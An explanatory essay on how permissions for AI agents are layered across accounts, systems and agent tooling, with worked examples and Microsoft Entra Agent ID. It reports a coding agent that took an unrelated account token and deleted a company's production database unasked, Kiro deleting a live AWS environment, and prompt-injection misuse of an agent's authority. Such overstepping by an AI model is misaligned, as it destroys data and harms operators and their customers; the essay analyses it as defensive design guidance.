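# Layered permissions for AI agents in enterprise systems

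## How permissions for an AI agent are layered

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. A tool is anything outside the model that the program can operate, such as a customer database search, a payment service or a mailbox. Each request to read, change or send something through a tool is a tool call. A company that uses an agent on its own systems has to decide which tool calls to allow, and it seldom does this in one place. The cloud platform, the database and the software that runs the agent each have their own rules, and the person who requested the work has their own access rights. What the agent can do depends on how these rules and rights combine.

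### Accounts, roles, tokens and scopes

Companies had ways to give people and programs access long before AI agents existed. An employee signs in to prove that an account is theirs, and the company's systems then check requests against what the account may do. Administrators almost always bundle these permissions into roles, such as "support clerk" or "payroll administrator", and assign people to the roles instead of setting permissions for each person.

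Programs can also have their own accounts, called service accounts, which have credentials and receive roles much as employees do. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that a program signed in with a service account can access everything the account can. If the account can read forty databases, the program can read all forty, even when its current job involves only one.

Programs often present a token instead of a password. A token is a string that represents an authorization someone has already given. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing tokens, and *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) sets out its current draft. The program asks the user for access, the user approves, an authorization server issues a token, and the service holding the data accepts it. Each token has a lifetime and a scope. The scope lists the kinds of access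 the token allows, such as reading a user's files but not updating them. Under the draft, tokens are meant to carry fewer privileges than the person granting them has. A program can also get a token on its own behalf, without involving a user, for access arranged beforehand.

Under OAuth, the authorization server evaluates the company's policies when it creates a token, and the service holding the data may later check only that the token is valid. If an administrator withdraws a permission in the meantime, the agent can therefore keep using it until the token expires.

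Standing access stays active whether or not a task needs it. *Setting Permissions for AI Agents* (2025), by the authorization software vendor Oso, ranks it as the biggest failure mode in AI systems and gives the example of a long-lived token that still works after the employee behind it has left. The alternative is temporary elevation, which gives a program or person extra access only for one task or period. Google Cloud supports this through impersonation, in which a user or another account authenticates as a more privileged service account and takes on its permissions.

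*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that standing access suits agents poorly because an agent does not know in advance which tool or object a task will require. It proposes separating the credential that proves which program is running from the authority to act, and granting that authority only after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call.

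### The account, the system and the agent

An agent's permissions have three layers. The account layer is the identity and credentials the agent acts under, such as a service account or a token that carries a user's identity. The system layer contains the rules that a cloud platform, database or application applies to what that identity may access. The agent layer contains the rules for which tools the agent may call, with which arguments, and for which user and task.

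The account and system layers work the same way for a language model as for a nightly backup script. The agent layer is newer, and it needs an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software checks a tool call and can refuse it. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is one commercial platform with such checks. An instruction telling the agent never to refund more than $100 is not an enforcement point, because nothing blocks a larger refund if the model attempts one. Surapani and colleagues give the general rule that a model's output is an input to the authorization decision and should never be the decision itself.

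The human user's own rights have no fixed place among the layers and are easy to leave out. With Microsoft's delegated access, a program acts for a signed-in user and can reach nothing that the user could not. With app-only access, the program acts as itself, with nobody signed in. As a delegated permission, Files.Read.All lets a program read the files that its user can read, but as an application permission, it lets the program read every file in the company's Microsoft tenant.

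If the agent carries a token for the user, the user's rights enter at the account layer, and the system layer then applies them. A company can also apply the user's limits at the agent layer by having the enforcement point look them up before each call, but this helps only to the extent that the lookup is correct and every call passes through the enforcement point. Many teams do neither and, according to Oso, start with one service account that can reach everything, because it is easy to set up. Oso gives the example of a payroll agent that answers employees' questions about their own salaries. The agent can read everyone's pay, but each employee is allowed to see only one record. Unless something reconciles the agent's access with the employee's, the agent may answer a question about a colleague's salary.

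### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard for judging any such arrangement is least privilege, the principle that a program or person gets only the access the task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a question of misuse arises. The paper also recommends two practices that least privilege relies on. Systems should check every access to every object, and they should refuse access by default, so that a forgotten case leads to a refusal that somebody notices.

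Companies have never come close to giving accounts only the permissions they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis across several clouds, in which accounts used 1% of the permissions they held. It also reports that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed. Some unused permissions are needed for emergencies, and vendors have reasons to publish alarming numbers, but 1% is so low that the excess would be large even after allowing for both. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes the excess to companies assigning permissions by role, because nobody could rewrite an employee's permissions for every task.

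Excess access can cause harm even when the program holding it works exactly as its programmers wrote it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account, tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its engineers gave a compiler permission to write to its home directory, SYSX, so that it could keep a statistics file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, and one day a user gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The user presumably had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

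Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a program tricked or misdirected in this way into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

The repairs went badly. The compiler could not refuse all files in SYSX, since some users had legitimate access there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added one. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. The rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators. Each new permission in the rule created security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are single objects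 that both identify a file and authorize their holder to use it. The user would then give the compiler the right to write to a particular file, instead of a file name that the compiler would look up using its own authority. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, sold a system built on capabilities, but his diagnosis does not depend on that product.

### Why an agent is harder to confine than a script

An engineer can read a fixed script and grant only the calls it contains. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no such script. Its task is given in ordinary language, and the right permissions become known only when the task arrives. In the paper's example, a developer tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent can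 open that issue and write in its comment box, but can touch nothing else in the session. The developer then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent should now lose permission to write, but it has already read the page, which may contain text from strangers. Any component that works out new permissions from the agent's whole context will read that text too. Wiping the context is secure but discards useful work.

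*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that software can compute an agent's permissions when a task is assigned, because the task arrives as text that a machine can process. No company could do this for its employees. An agent also cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. That last point seems the right standard for judging any design. The weak step is computing the permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues note that people leave their tasks underspecified, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* adds that an estimate of the access a task needs can be too narrow or too broad.

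The phrase "the access the task needs" is also ambiguous, because one task can have several plans. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an agent that has to prepare a report from approved records. It could process the records locally, or it could fetch a larger dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Every permission in the hosted plan may be necessary for that plan but not for the report. Let A(π) be the permissions that a plan π requires and E the permissions the agent has. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for a plan of adequate quality with A(π) ⊆ E, meaning that the agent already has every permission the plan requires, and ask for more only if it finds none.

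Agents left to choose their own tools often pick ones with more privilege than necessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to change this behavior by instructing agents to prefer minimally privileged tools and to retry at the same level before escalating, and by training them to treat escalation as a last resort. Either method might reduce the number of bad choices, but neither removes any permissions, so the system and agent layers must still be designed for agents that sometimes choose too much privilege.

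Agents also make the confused deputy problem worse. In Hardy's example, the compiler opened files in two identifiable places. An agent takes in its user's request, tool descriptions, emails and web pages as one stream of text, and any of it may influence the next call. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them with its own authority. Zhou and Zhang distinguish text that supplies details for a permitted action from text that would add a new permission. If the user has permitted a message to a partner's contact, the agent may use a company directory to find out that the contact is Alice. If a retrieved document includes an instruction to copy in Bob, the agent would need a new permission, which the document has no authority to grant.

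### The combining rule

Every rule in the three layers does one of three jobs. A grant gives a permission. A ceiling gives nothing itself but caps what grants can give. A prohibition refuses a named action whatever the grants and ceilings allow. If G₁, G₂ and so on are the sets of permissions in the grants, C₁, C₂ and so on the sets that each ceiling allows, and D the prohibited set, then the effective permissions E, what the agent can do once everything is combined, are

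E = [(G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ …) ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ …] − D

An agent has the permissions that at least one grant gives, every ceiling allows, and no prohibition names. A grant and a ceiling can look alike on an administrator's screen but have opposite effects. Grants combine by union, so adding one can widen access but never narrow it, while ceilings combine by intersection, so adding one can narrow access but never widen it.

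Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, applies a version of this rule. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes how the system combines the grants attached to an account with those attached to a resource, and limits the result to what the ceilings also allow. An explicit deny overrides any permission that results. The ceilings include "permissions boundaries" on single accounts and "service control policies" across a company's accounts. According to AWS (2025), requests are refused by default. The software first checks all the policies for a prohibition and refuses the request if it finds one. It then checks the request against each ceiling that applies.

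AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* shows that a permissions boundary limits what a user can do but doesn't grant any permissions. In its example, an administrator gives a user named Shirley a boundary that allows three services, but grants her only the permission to create new users, which is outside the boundary. Shirley can't do anything, because the boundary blocks her only grant and doesn't itself give her access to the three services.

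The formula has exceptions in practice. A policy attached to a resource can allow a named user to take an action that the user's boundary does not list. In AWS's example, a user named Nikhil can fetch a stored secret because the secret's own policy allows it. Nikhil still cannot write to a protected log store, even with a similar policy, because the boundary explicitly denies it. Administrators who need a limit to hold against grants made elsewhere therefore need to write it as an explicit denial.

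The formula is also an idealisation for agents. AWS evaluates its own policies together, but no single piece of software computes E across a cloud platform, a customer database and the agent's tool list. The intersection results from each call having to pass one check after another. If a call can bypass a check, the corresponding set no longer belongs in the formula.

### A refund agent, worked through

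In an invented example, a retailer's agent helps support clerks with refunds and signs in with a service account. The account's role grants `read_order`, `refund_small` (up to $100), `refund_large` (above $100), `edit_price` and `delete_order`. The customer database's own access list adds `read_customer` and `export_customers`. The account has seven permissions in total.

Four ceilings apply:

- The company ceiling for all software accounts allows everything in the example except `delete_order`.
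- The clerk who is using the agent has the rights `read_order`, `read_customer`, `refund_small` and `close_ticket`.
- The agent's tool list covers `read_order`, `read_customer`, `export_customers`, `refund_small`, `refund_large` and `close_ticket`. Exporting is there because one database tool happens to do both reading and exporting.
- The task is to refund a damaged kettle on order 7731 and close the ticket. It allows `read_order`, `refund_small`, `refund_large` and `close_ticket`, for that order only.

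Finally, the security team prohibits `export_customers` to every software account.

| Permission | Granted | Company ceiling | Clerk's rights | Tool list | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| `refund_small` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| `refund_large` | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | refused |
| `read_customer` | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | refused |
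| `export_customers` | yes | yes | no | yes | no | refused, and prohibited |
| `edit_price` | yes | yes | no | no | no | refused |
| `delete_order` | yes | no | no | no | no | refused |
| `close_ticket` | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | refused |

Two of the seven granted permissions remain in effect, so the agent can read order 7731 and refund up to $100 on it. The agent cannot use `close_ticket`, even though all four ceilings allow it, because nobody granted that permission to the service account.

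If a company removes the task layer by giving an agent one fixed set of permissions for all its work, the agent can again use `read_customer` and access the orders other than 7731. Removing only the company ceiling would currently change nothing because three other ceilings also exclude `delete_order`, but this overlap is not a reason to remove it.

Suppose next that every layer is in place, but the order system receives only the service account's credential and no information about the clerk. The clerk's $100 limit is still in the staff records, but no check uses it. The table loses its column for the clerk's rights, `refund_large` becomes available again, and a clerk who may refund only $100 can get the agent to refund $400. A customer can do the same with a well-placed instruction in an email. This is the same failure as in Hardy's compiler example, because the refund service checks the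 agent's authority without knowing who made the request.

In the worst case, the agent gets the service account's raw credential and calls the company's services directly, bypassing the enforcement point. The tool list, the task and the clerk's permissions then no longer limit it. The agent can read any customer's data, refund any amount on any order and edit prices. Only the company ceiling still blocks `delete_order`, and only the prohibition stops the export. Access well beyond what the job required also led to the deletion at the company PocketOS in 2026.

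Details of a permission can be lost between layers even when each check works. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential but can't enforce the restriction to Alice because the credential doesn't include it. The refund agent's limit to order 7731 can be lost in the same way. If the order system doesn't support credentials for a single order, only the agent layer can enforce that limit.

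### What tight permissions cost

The table already shows the first drawback of layered permissions, which is that they can block legitimate actions. The clerk wanted the ticket closed and every ceiling allowed it, but the agent failed because it lacked a grant. If the refund had required looking up the customer's address, the task layer would have refused that too. Zhou and Zhang describe a tradeoff for designers, in which blocking some permitted operations keeps the restrictions intact but loses useful work. Testing tends to reveal such refusals in a fixed script, but an agent may run into a new one on any task.

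Somebody then has to widen the access or do the step by hand, and waiting for people is the second drawback. Often a person must allow or refuse an action through an approval prompt before the agent takes it. Since an agent can carry out thousands of actions in minutes, Oso suggests that people approve each type of risky action once rather than every instance. This saves a lot of waiting, but it gives the agent something close to standing access for that type of action. Zhou and Zhang would reuse an approval only while its conditions still hold, and group related calls into one clearly bounded request. Oso notes that every automated check also adds time, and that a system that reuses earlier results to save time may act on permissions that have since changed.

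The third drawback is administrative work, which starts before the agent has done anything. To let one employee create user accounts safely, the administrator in AWS's example writes three separate policies, one of which stops that employee from creating users with no upper limit on their permissions. Google Cloud warns that companies lose track of what each service account is for, and advises them to find and disable unused accounts, then delete them once they are sure the accounts aren't needed. An agent also has a tool list to maintain. Surapani and colleagues recommend reviewing the agent's permissions whenever a tool is added or a tool's description changes, because the agent can gain abilities without any change to its code. They also warn that if registering an agent is too laborious, staff will run agents unregistered, on shared keys or their own logins, and downstream systems may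 then record only a generic key and not who asked for what.

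## Two production outages traced to broad access

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. Four months earlier, engineers at Amazon Web Services had let an agent change a live system, and according to the Financial Times, a customer-facing service was down for 13 hours. Both agents had valid credentials that allowed more than the job needed, and no attacker was involved in either case.

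### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (the disk storage attached to a service) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

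To do that, the agent needed a credential, and it found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the volume's identifier and the name of an operation, `volumeDelete`. Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds, the deletion erased PocketOS's production data and the backups stored with the volume. The newest backup that Crane could still recover was three months old.

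On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The figure of about 30 hours associated with the case comes from Crane's post and refers to the time since the deletion, not the length of the outage. When Crane wrote the post, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was by then running again on the old backup, with three months of records missing. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

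Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The model generated a reply stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This reply is weaker evidence than the confession Crane calls it, because a model asked to explain its earlier steps will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Still, the explanation fits the events, since the agent was working in staging and had no evident reason to touch production.

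The same reply listed rules that the agent had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane confirms that the rules matched Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own. The rules were written in a prompt and had no enforcement point. Cursor advertises controls that can block destructive commands, as well as a planning mode that restricts the agent to reading. Crane points to an earlier bug in that mode, which a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025 after an agent deleted files despite an explicit order to stop. Controls at the agent layer can therefore fail too, but it is unclear whether any were active during the PocketOS outage.

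### Railway's four kinds of credential

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He lists Railway's four kinds of credential from broadest to narrowest, and the table below follows his order. The last column shows how the documented limits would apply to the PocketOS deletion.

| Credential | What it reaches | Could it delete a production volume? |
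|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Yes |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment of one project | Only if the environment is production |
| OAuth token | What the user agrees to share with an outside application | Only if the user has shared that access |

The token in the file was an account token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, which made every one of them "effectively root", with full administrator powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens had been available, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. The on-screen wording probably added to the confusion, because according to Railway's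 developer documentation, *Public API*, users get an account token by selecting "No workspace", which sounds like less access than selecting one.

Abdelwahab is right that PocketOS could have limited the token to one environment. But Crane is right about operations, because Railway documents no way to restrict an account, workspace or project token to a single kind of action, such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live services, as custom domains usually do, the narrowest ordinary token for the job was a project token for production. That token would have protected PocketOS's other environments, but nothing in Railway's documentation suggests that it would have prevented the agent from deleting the production volume.

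OAuth comes closer to what Crane wanted. The user picks which workspaces or projects to share, and an application cannot get a higher level of access than the user has. But Railway built OAuth for outside applications that act for a user, and a developer who wants to change a domain from the command line has little reason to set up such an application.

### Why the dashboard had an undo and the API did not

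Railway had already added a safeguard against accidental deletion. Deleting a volume was permanent until August 2025, when Railway's *Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) announced a 48-hour grace period in which users could restore a deleted volume with one click. The announcement mentioned no exceptions. When sungkhum asked about the PocketOS case on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the company replied that all deletions made in its web dashboard went through the grace period. The agent's request had called a different operation, which skipped it.

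Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to run any authenticated request immediately. This is reasonable for scripts because the people who write them decide on a deletion before the script runs. The undo was most obviously useful on the website, where a person is more likely to pick the wrong volume. An agent calls the API as a script does but chooses its actions as it goes, like a person, and at Railway it got the protection designed for scripts.

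Within a week, Railway changed the API so that volume deletions made through it also wait 48 hours, according to the company's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). It also delayed backup deletions. Crane had complained that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, where they protected against very little. Abdelwahab answered that Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The recovery suggests that usable copies did survive. But Crane could not see them, and for more than a day Railway could not say whether it could restore the data, so a customer could not have relied on them when planning for recovery.

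Railway's tokens have changed less. Abdelwahab promised to revisit how users create them, and Railway now advises developers to choose the narrowest token that does the job. As of December 2026, the documentation still describes the same token types and no way to limit a token to specific operations.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools. The user signs in through a browser and selects which projects to share, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent that finds an account token on the same machine can still bypass the server, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

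### The AWS Cost Explorer disruption

A Railway account token grants all of its owner's permissions, so the PocketOS agent in effect had a person's access to the whole platform. Something similar appears to have happened at Amazon in mid-December 2025.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a February 2026 Financial Times report on the case. Four people familiar with the matter said AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person to approve the changes, as AWS would normally have required. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem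 without intervention, and that the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

Employees linked a second incident to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS entirely false. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson then said the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

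Amazon attributed the December disruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region, and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. The company argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before taking any action. Amazon called the event brief but did not give a duration. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

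Much of this reply holds up. AWS checks permissions against the role behind a request, so if that role could delete the environment, an engineer typing the command or a badly written script could have deleted it too. A better model would not have narrowed the role's permissions. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that engineers shouldn't have that much access to production without peer review, "AI or not".

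"User error" is a less convincing label. One engineer may well have used the wrong role, but the company's access rules let that role reach production without a second approval. Amazon's remedies included changing those rules to require peer review for production access. The Decoder finds the timing hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation, since the safeguards should not have needed changing if the user was at fault. That objection proves little by itself, because companies also add safeguards against user error, but it is a reason to assign part of the fault to whoever designed the access.

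Amazon is right that the role would have allowed any tool to do this, but that doesn't account for how likely the deletion was. Some engineers have surely deleted and rebuilt a live system to solve a problem, but most would at least pause first. An agent, unlike a script, chooses its own steps, and it can use any permission in the role, including ones the engineer doesn't know about. If the access at AWS really was broader than anyone expected, it included permissions of this kind.

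Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though it gave no figures. Even if that is right, the total number of errors also depends on the number of actions. An agent with the same error rate as an engineer makes ten times as many errors if it takes ten times as many actions. Amazon was meanwhile pushing for more use, and its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

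If Kiro asks for approval before every action by default, either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask. Amazon hasn't said which. The senior employee's remark about a lack of intervention suggests the second, but doesn't settle it.

### What an agent inherits from an employee

When an agent runs under an employee's login or role and the company adds no other limits, the agent can do everything the employee can and nothing more. This would keep a payroll agent from showing one employee another's salary, but the agent also gets any rights the employee should not have had or never uses.

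The most cited number for those unused rights is 96%, from a study by Oso and the data security company Cyera. The study covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions, but accounts of it differ on what the 96% measures. In Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), it is the share of granted permissions that nobody exercised over 90 days. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) applies the figure to permissions in its title but to workers in its text, which says that only 4 in 100 workers take any action in most applications and the other 96 never open them. An article in SC Media gives 96% as the share of employees who do not fully use their access, which is a much weaker claim because it would include someone who uses 99 out of 100 permissions.

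Oso and Cyera both add that workers who use an application exercise 17% of their permissions in it. If 4% of workers were active and everybody held equally many permissions, total use would be about 0.7% (0.04 × 0.17), but the reported total is 4%. For both the 17% figure and the 4% total to hold, active users must have about 24% of all permissions (0.04 ÷ 0.17). That is possible if, for example, a few heavily used applications account for many of the permissions, which the phrase "most applications" allows. But the share of workers who are active and the share of permissions that are used are separate measurements, and the headline 4% is the share of permissions.

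Oso also defines use generously. If a worker has permission to read a thousand documents and reads one, that permission counts as fully used. The study separately found that workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. This second figure may be more useful to a company about to give an agent an employee's login, because a permission in regular use can still expose a lot of data that the employee never opens. The study also found that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

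These findings call for caution, partly because Oso and Cyera sell products that reduce excess access. Their sample comes from companies that already invest in such tools, and Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, thinks the average company is "almost certainly worse", which is plausible but unmeasured. In a 90-day window, a permission used only to close the annual accounts appears unused for most of the year, so Cyera overstates its case when it claims companies can revoke unused access without anyone noticing. The data come from workplace applications, so they can't show how broad engineers' roles at AWS were.

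The bigger problem is that Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* draws a conclusion about agents from data on how people use their access. Neray argues in it that human judgment and slowness made excess permissions tolerable, and that agents have neither. The study did not observe agents, and Oso labels its own comparison, in which an agent reads every reachable record within seconds, as illustrative. PocketOS and the AWS case are better evidence on this point, though they are only two cases and Amazon disputes one of them. In each, the agent apparently used a permission that the person behind it had not planned to use.

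### Which layer would have stopped each deletion

At PocketOS, the account layer could have stopped the agent with the least effort, by keeping the domain token out of its reach. A developer could store the token in a password manager and fetch it when a domain needs changing. That takes a minute or so each time, and a small company probably doesn't change its domains often. Limiting the token to one environment would have taken even less effort, but would have prevented the deletion only if the domains were outside production. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented it wherever the domains were, but Railway did not offer one.

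Railway's 48-hour delay works at the system layer. It wouldn't have stopped the request, and PocketOS would still have lost its database until somebody noticed and restored it, but the result would have been a short interruption instead of a weekend of rebuilding bookings. The delay has almost no effect on normal work, since scripts can make the same call as before and customers only have to wait two days for the data to be permanently deleted. However, it covers only the deletion of volumes. An agent with a database password could still empty the tables or overwrite the records inside a volume, and the delay would not make that data recoverable.

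Crane asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Typing the volume's name would not qualify, because an agent can do that too. A code sent to a person's phone would qualify, but every automated script that deletes a volume would then have to wait for that person. Railway chose a delay, which avoids this problem and seems better for a platform with many unattended scripts.

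The agent layer offered another chance to stop the deletion, because the agent had to run a shell command to reach Railway. A tool list is little help here, since an agent that may run any shell command can call any service it can reach and find a credential for. An approval prompt would have shown a person the word `volumeDelete` before the command ran, but coding agents run so many commands that the person might have stopped reading the prompts by then.

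The most direct fix for Cost Explorer was to give the agent a narrower role than the engineer's. If that role had let the agent change the environment but not delete it, AWS would have blocked Kiro's reported plan, whatever the engineer's role permitted. Such a role is possible when agents have identities separate from their users', as they do with Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Someone still has to write the role, and an engineer has to rebuild the environment on the rare occasions when that is necessary.

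Amazon chose peer review for production access instead. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Review takes a second person's time, which is hardest to get during an outage at night, when few colleagues are awake. If the colleague approves only the engineer's access, Kiro could still carry out a deletion afterwards. Approving each change would catch the deletion, but the engineer would lose much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

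Amazon's retail business faced a similar choice in March 2026, after four severe incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one incident involved such a tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Restricting the tool's permissions would have made no difference there, because a person made the change. Limiting what the engineer could affect would have helped, and Amazon conceded that its systems had let the error spread too far.

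Requiring approval for changes interrupts an agent less often when it mostly reads data. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the systems behind Kiro. Within 14 minutes of one alarm, it had written a diagnosis and left the decision to the engineer on call. Since 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, a company could require approval for all the others and interrupt about 3 calls in 100. Somarouthu works on the product, and investigating alarms requires unusually few changes. An agent that repairs systems, as Kiro was reportedly doing in December, has to make changes, so a larger share of its calls would have to wait for a person.

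## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: a separate identity for each agent

Microsoft Entra is the directory service where a company keeps the accounts of its employees and its software. Entra Agent ID adds accounts for AI agents, so that an agent can have its own permissions instead of using its operator's, as Kiro reportedly did at AWS. HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* dates the product's general release to 1 May 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, every new agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, now receives an Agent ID, and companies cannot opt out.

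Simons (2025), who has long worked on identity at Microsoft, wanted agents to have separate accounts partly so that logs would show when an agent had acted on behalf of an employee. If the agent borrows the employee's login, the logs show only the employee's name. The number of agents was another reason. In *Riding the AI Wave*, Simons expected Microsoft itself to have more than a million active agents within two years, and noted that agents often run for only a couple of weeks. Administrators can't set up a million short-lived accounts one at a time. With Agent ID, they can approve a type of agent once, and the approval applies to every agent of that type.

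### Credentials on the blueprint, permissions on the agent

A developer first creates an agent identity blueprint, the template for one type of agent. The blueprint holds the credentials, along with the settings that all agents of that type share.

When a company adds the blueprint to its tenant, which is its own directory in Microsoft's cloud, Entra creates a blueprint principal to represent the blueprint there. Administrators use this principal to grant permissions to all agents of that type. The principal cannot use most of those permissions itself. It mainly creates and removes agent identities.

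An agent identity is the account that a running agent works under. It can inherit permissions from the blueprint principal and also have some of its own. It has no credentials. Microsoft also lets a company record a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent.

Some systems accept only user accounts, so an agent that needs a mailbox or a place in a team's chat can have an agent user account as well. Each agent identity can have at most one. The account has no password and can sign in only through its agent identity. Microsoft describes the account's permissions as similar to a guest's and bars the account from privileged administrator roles.

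Microsoft gives the example of a company with a "Sales Assistant Agent" in five versions, one each for North America, South America, large enterprises, smaller businesses and startups. Each version has its own agent identity, but all five come from the same blueprint, so an administrator can stop them all by disabling the blueprint.

Getting access takes two steps. If the South American assistant needs to read a calendar, the blueprint first uses its credential to obtain an exchange token that names the assistant. The assistant's agent identity then presents this token and receives an access token for the calendar service. According to Compass Security, a security firm that tested Agent ID in 2026, the blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identity holds the permissions. Microsoft states on one page that each agent has its own credentials, but Compass tried to add credentials to an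 agent identity and could not.

### Whose rights limit the agent

Microsoft supports three ways for an agent to act, and the user's rights matter in only one of them.

| How the agent acts | Whose access the token represents | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| On its own authority | The agent's | The application permissions that the agent has |
| On behalf of a signed-in user | The user's, with the agent named as the one acting | The agent's delegated permissions and the user's own rights |
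| Through its own user account | The agent user account's | The agent's delegated permissions and whatever that account can reach |

Administrators grant all the permissions for an agent that acts on its own authority, as Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* explains. This suits an agent that works at night with nobody signed in. But if employees can give such an agent tasks, Entra does not compare their rights with the agent's. Without a check at the agent layer, the agent can become a confused deputy, using its own permissions to do something for an employee that the employee isn't allowed to do.

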